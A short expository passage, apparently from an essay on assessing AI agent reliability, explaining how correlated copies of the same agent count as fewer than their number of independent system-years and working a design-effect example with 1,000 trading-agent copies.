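Counting correlated copies as independent exposure errs in the other direction. If the firm runs 1,000 copies of the agent for a year, it gets less evidence than 1,000 independent system-years would provide. The copies share the same weights and trade in the same market, so they would probably fail together, as Ariane 5's two identical units did. To adjust roughly for this, statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is that number and ρ is the correlation between any two. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, the firm has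 the equivalent of about 91 independent system-years, and the upper bound rises from 3 in 1,000 to about 3 in 100. If the copies behave identically in a crash, all 1,000 provide no more evidence about crashes than one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".
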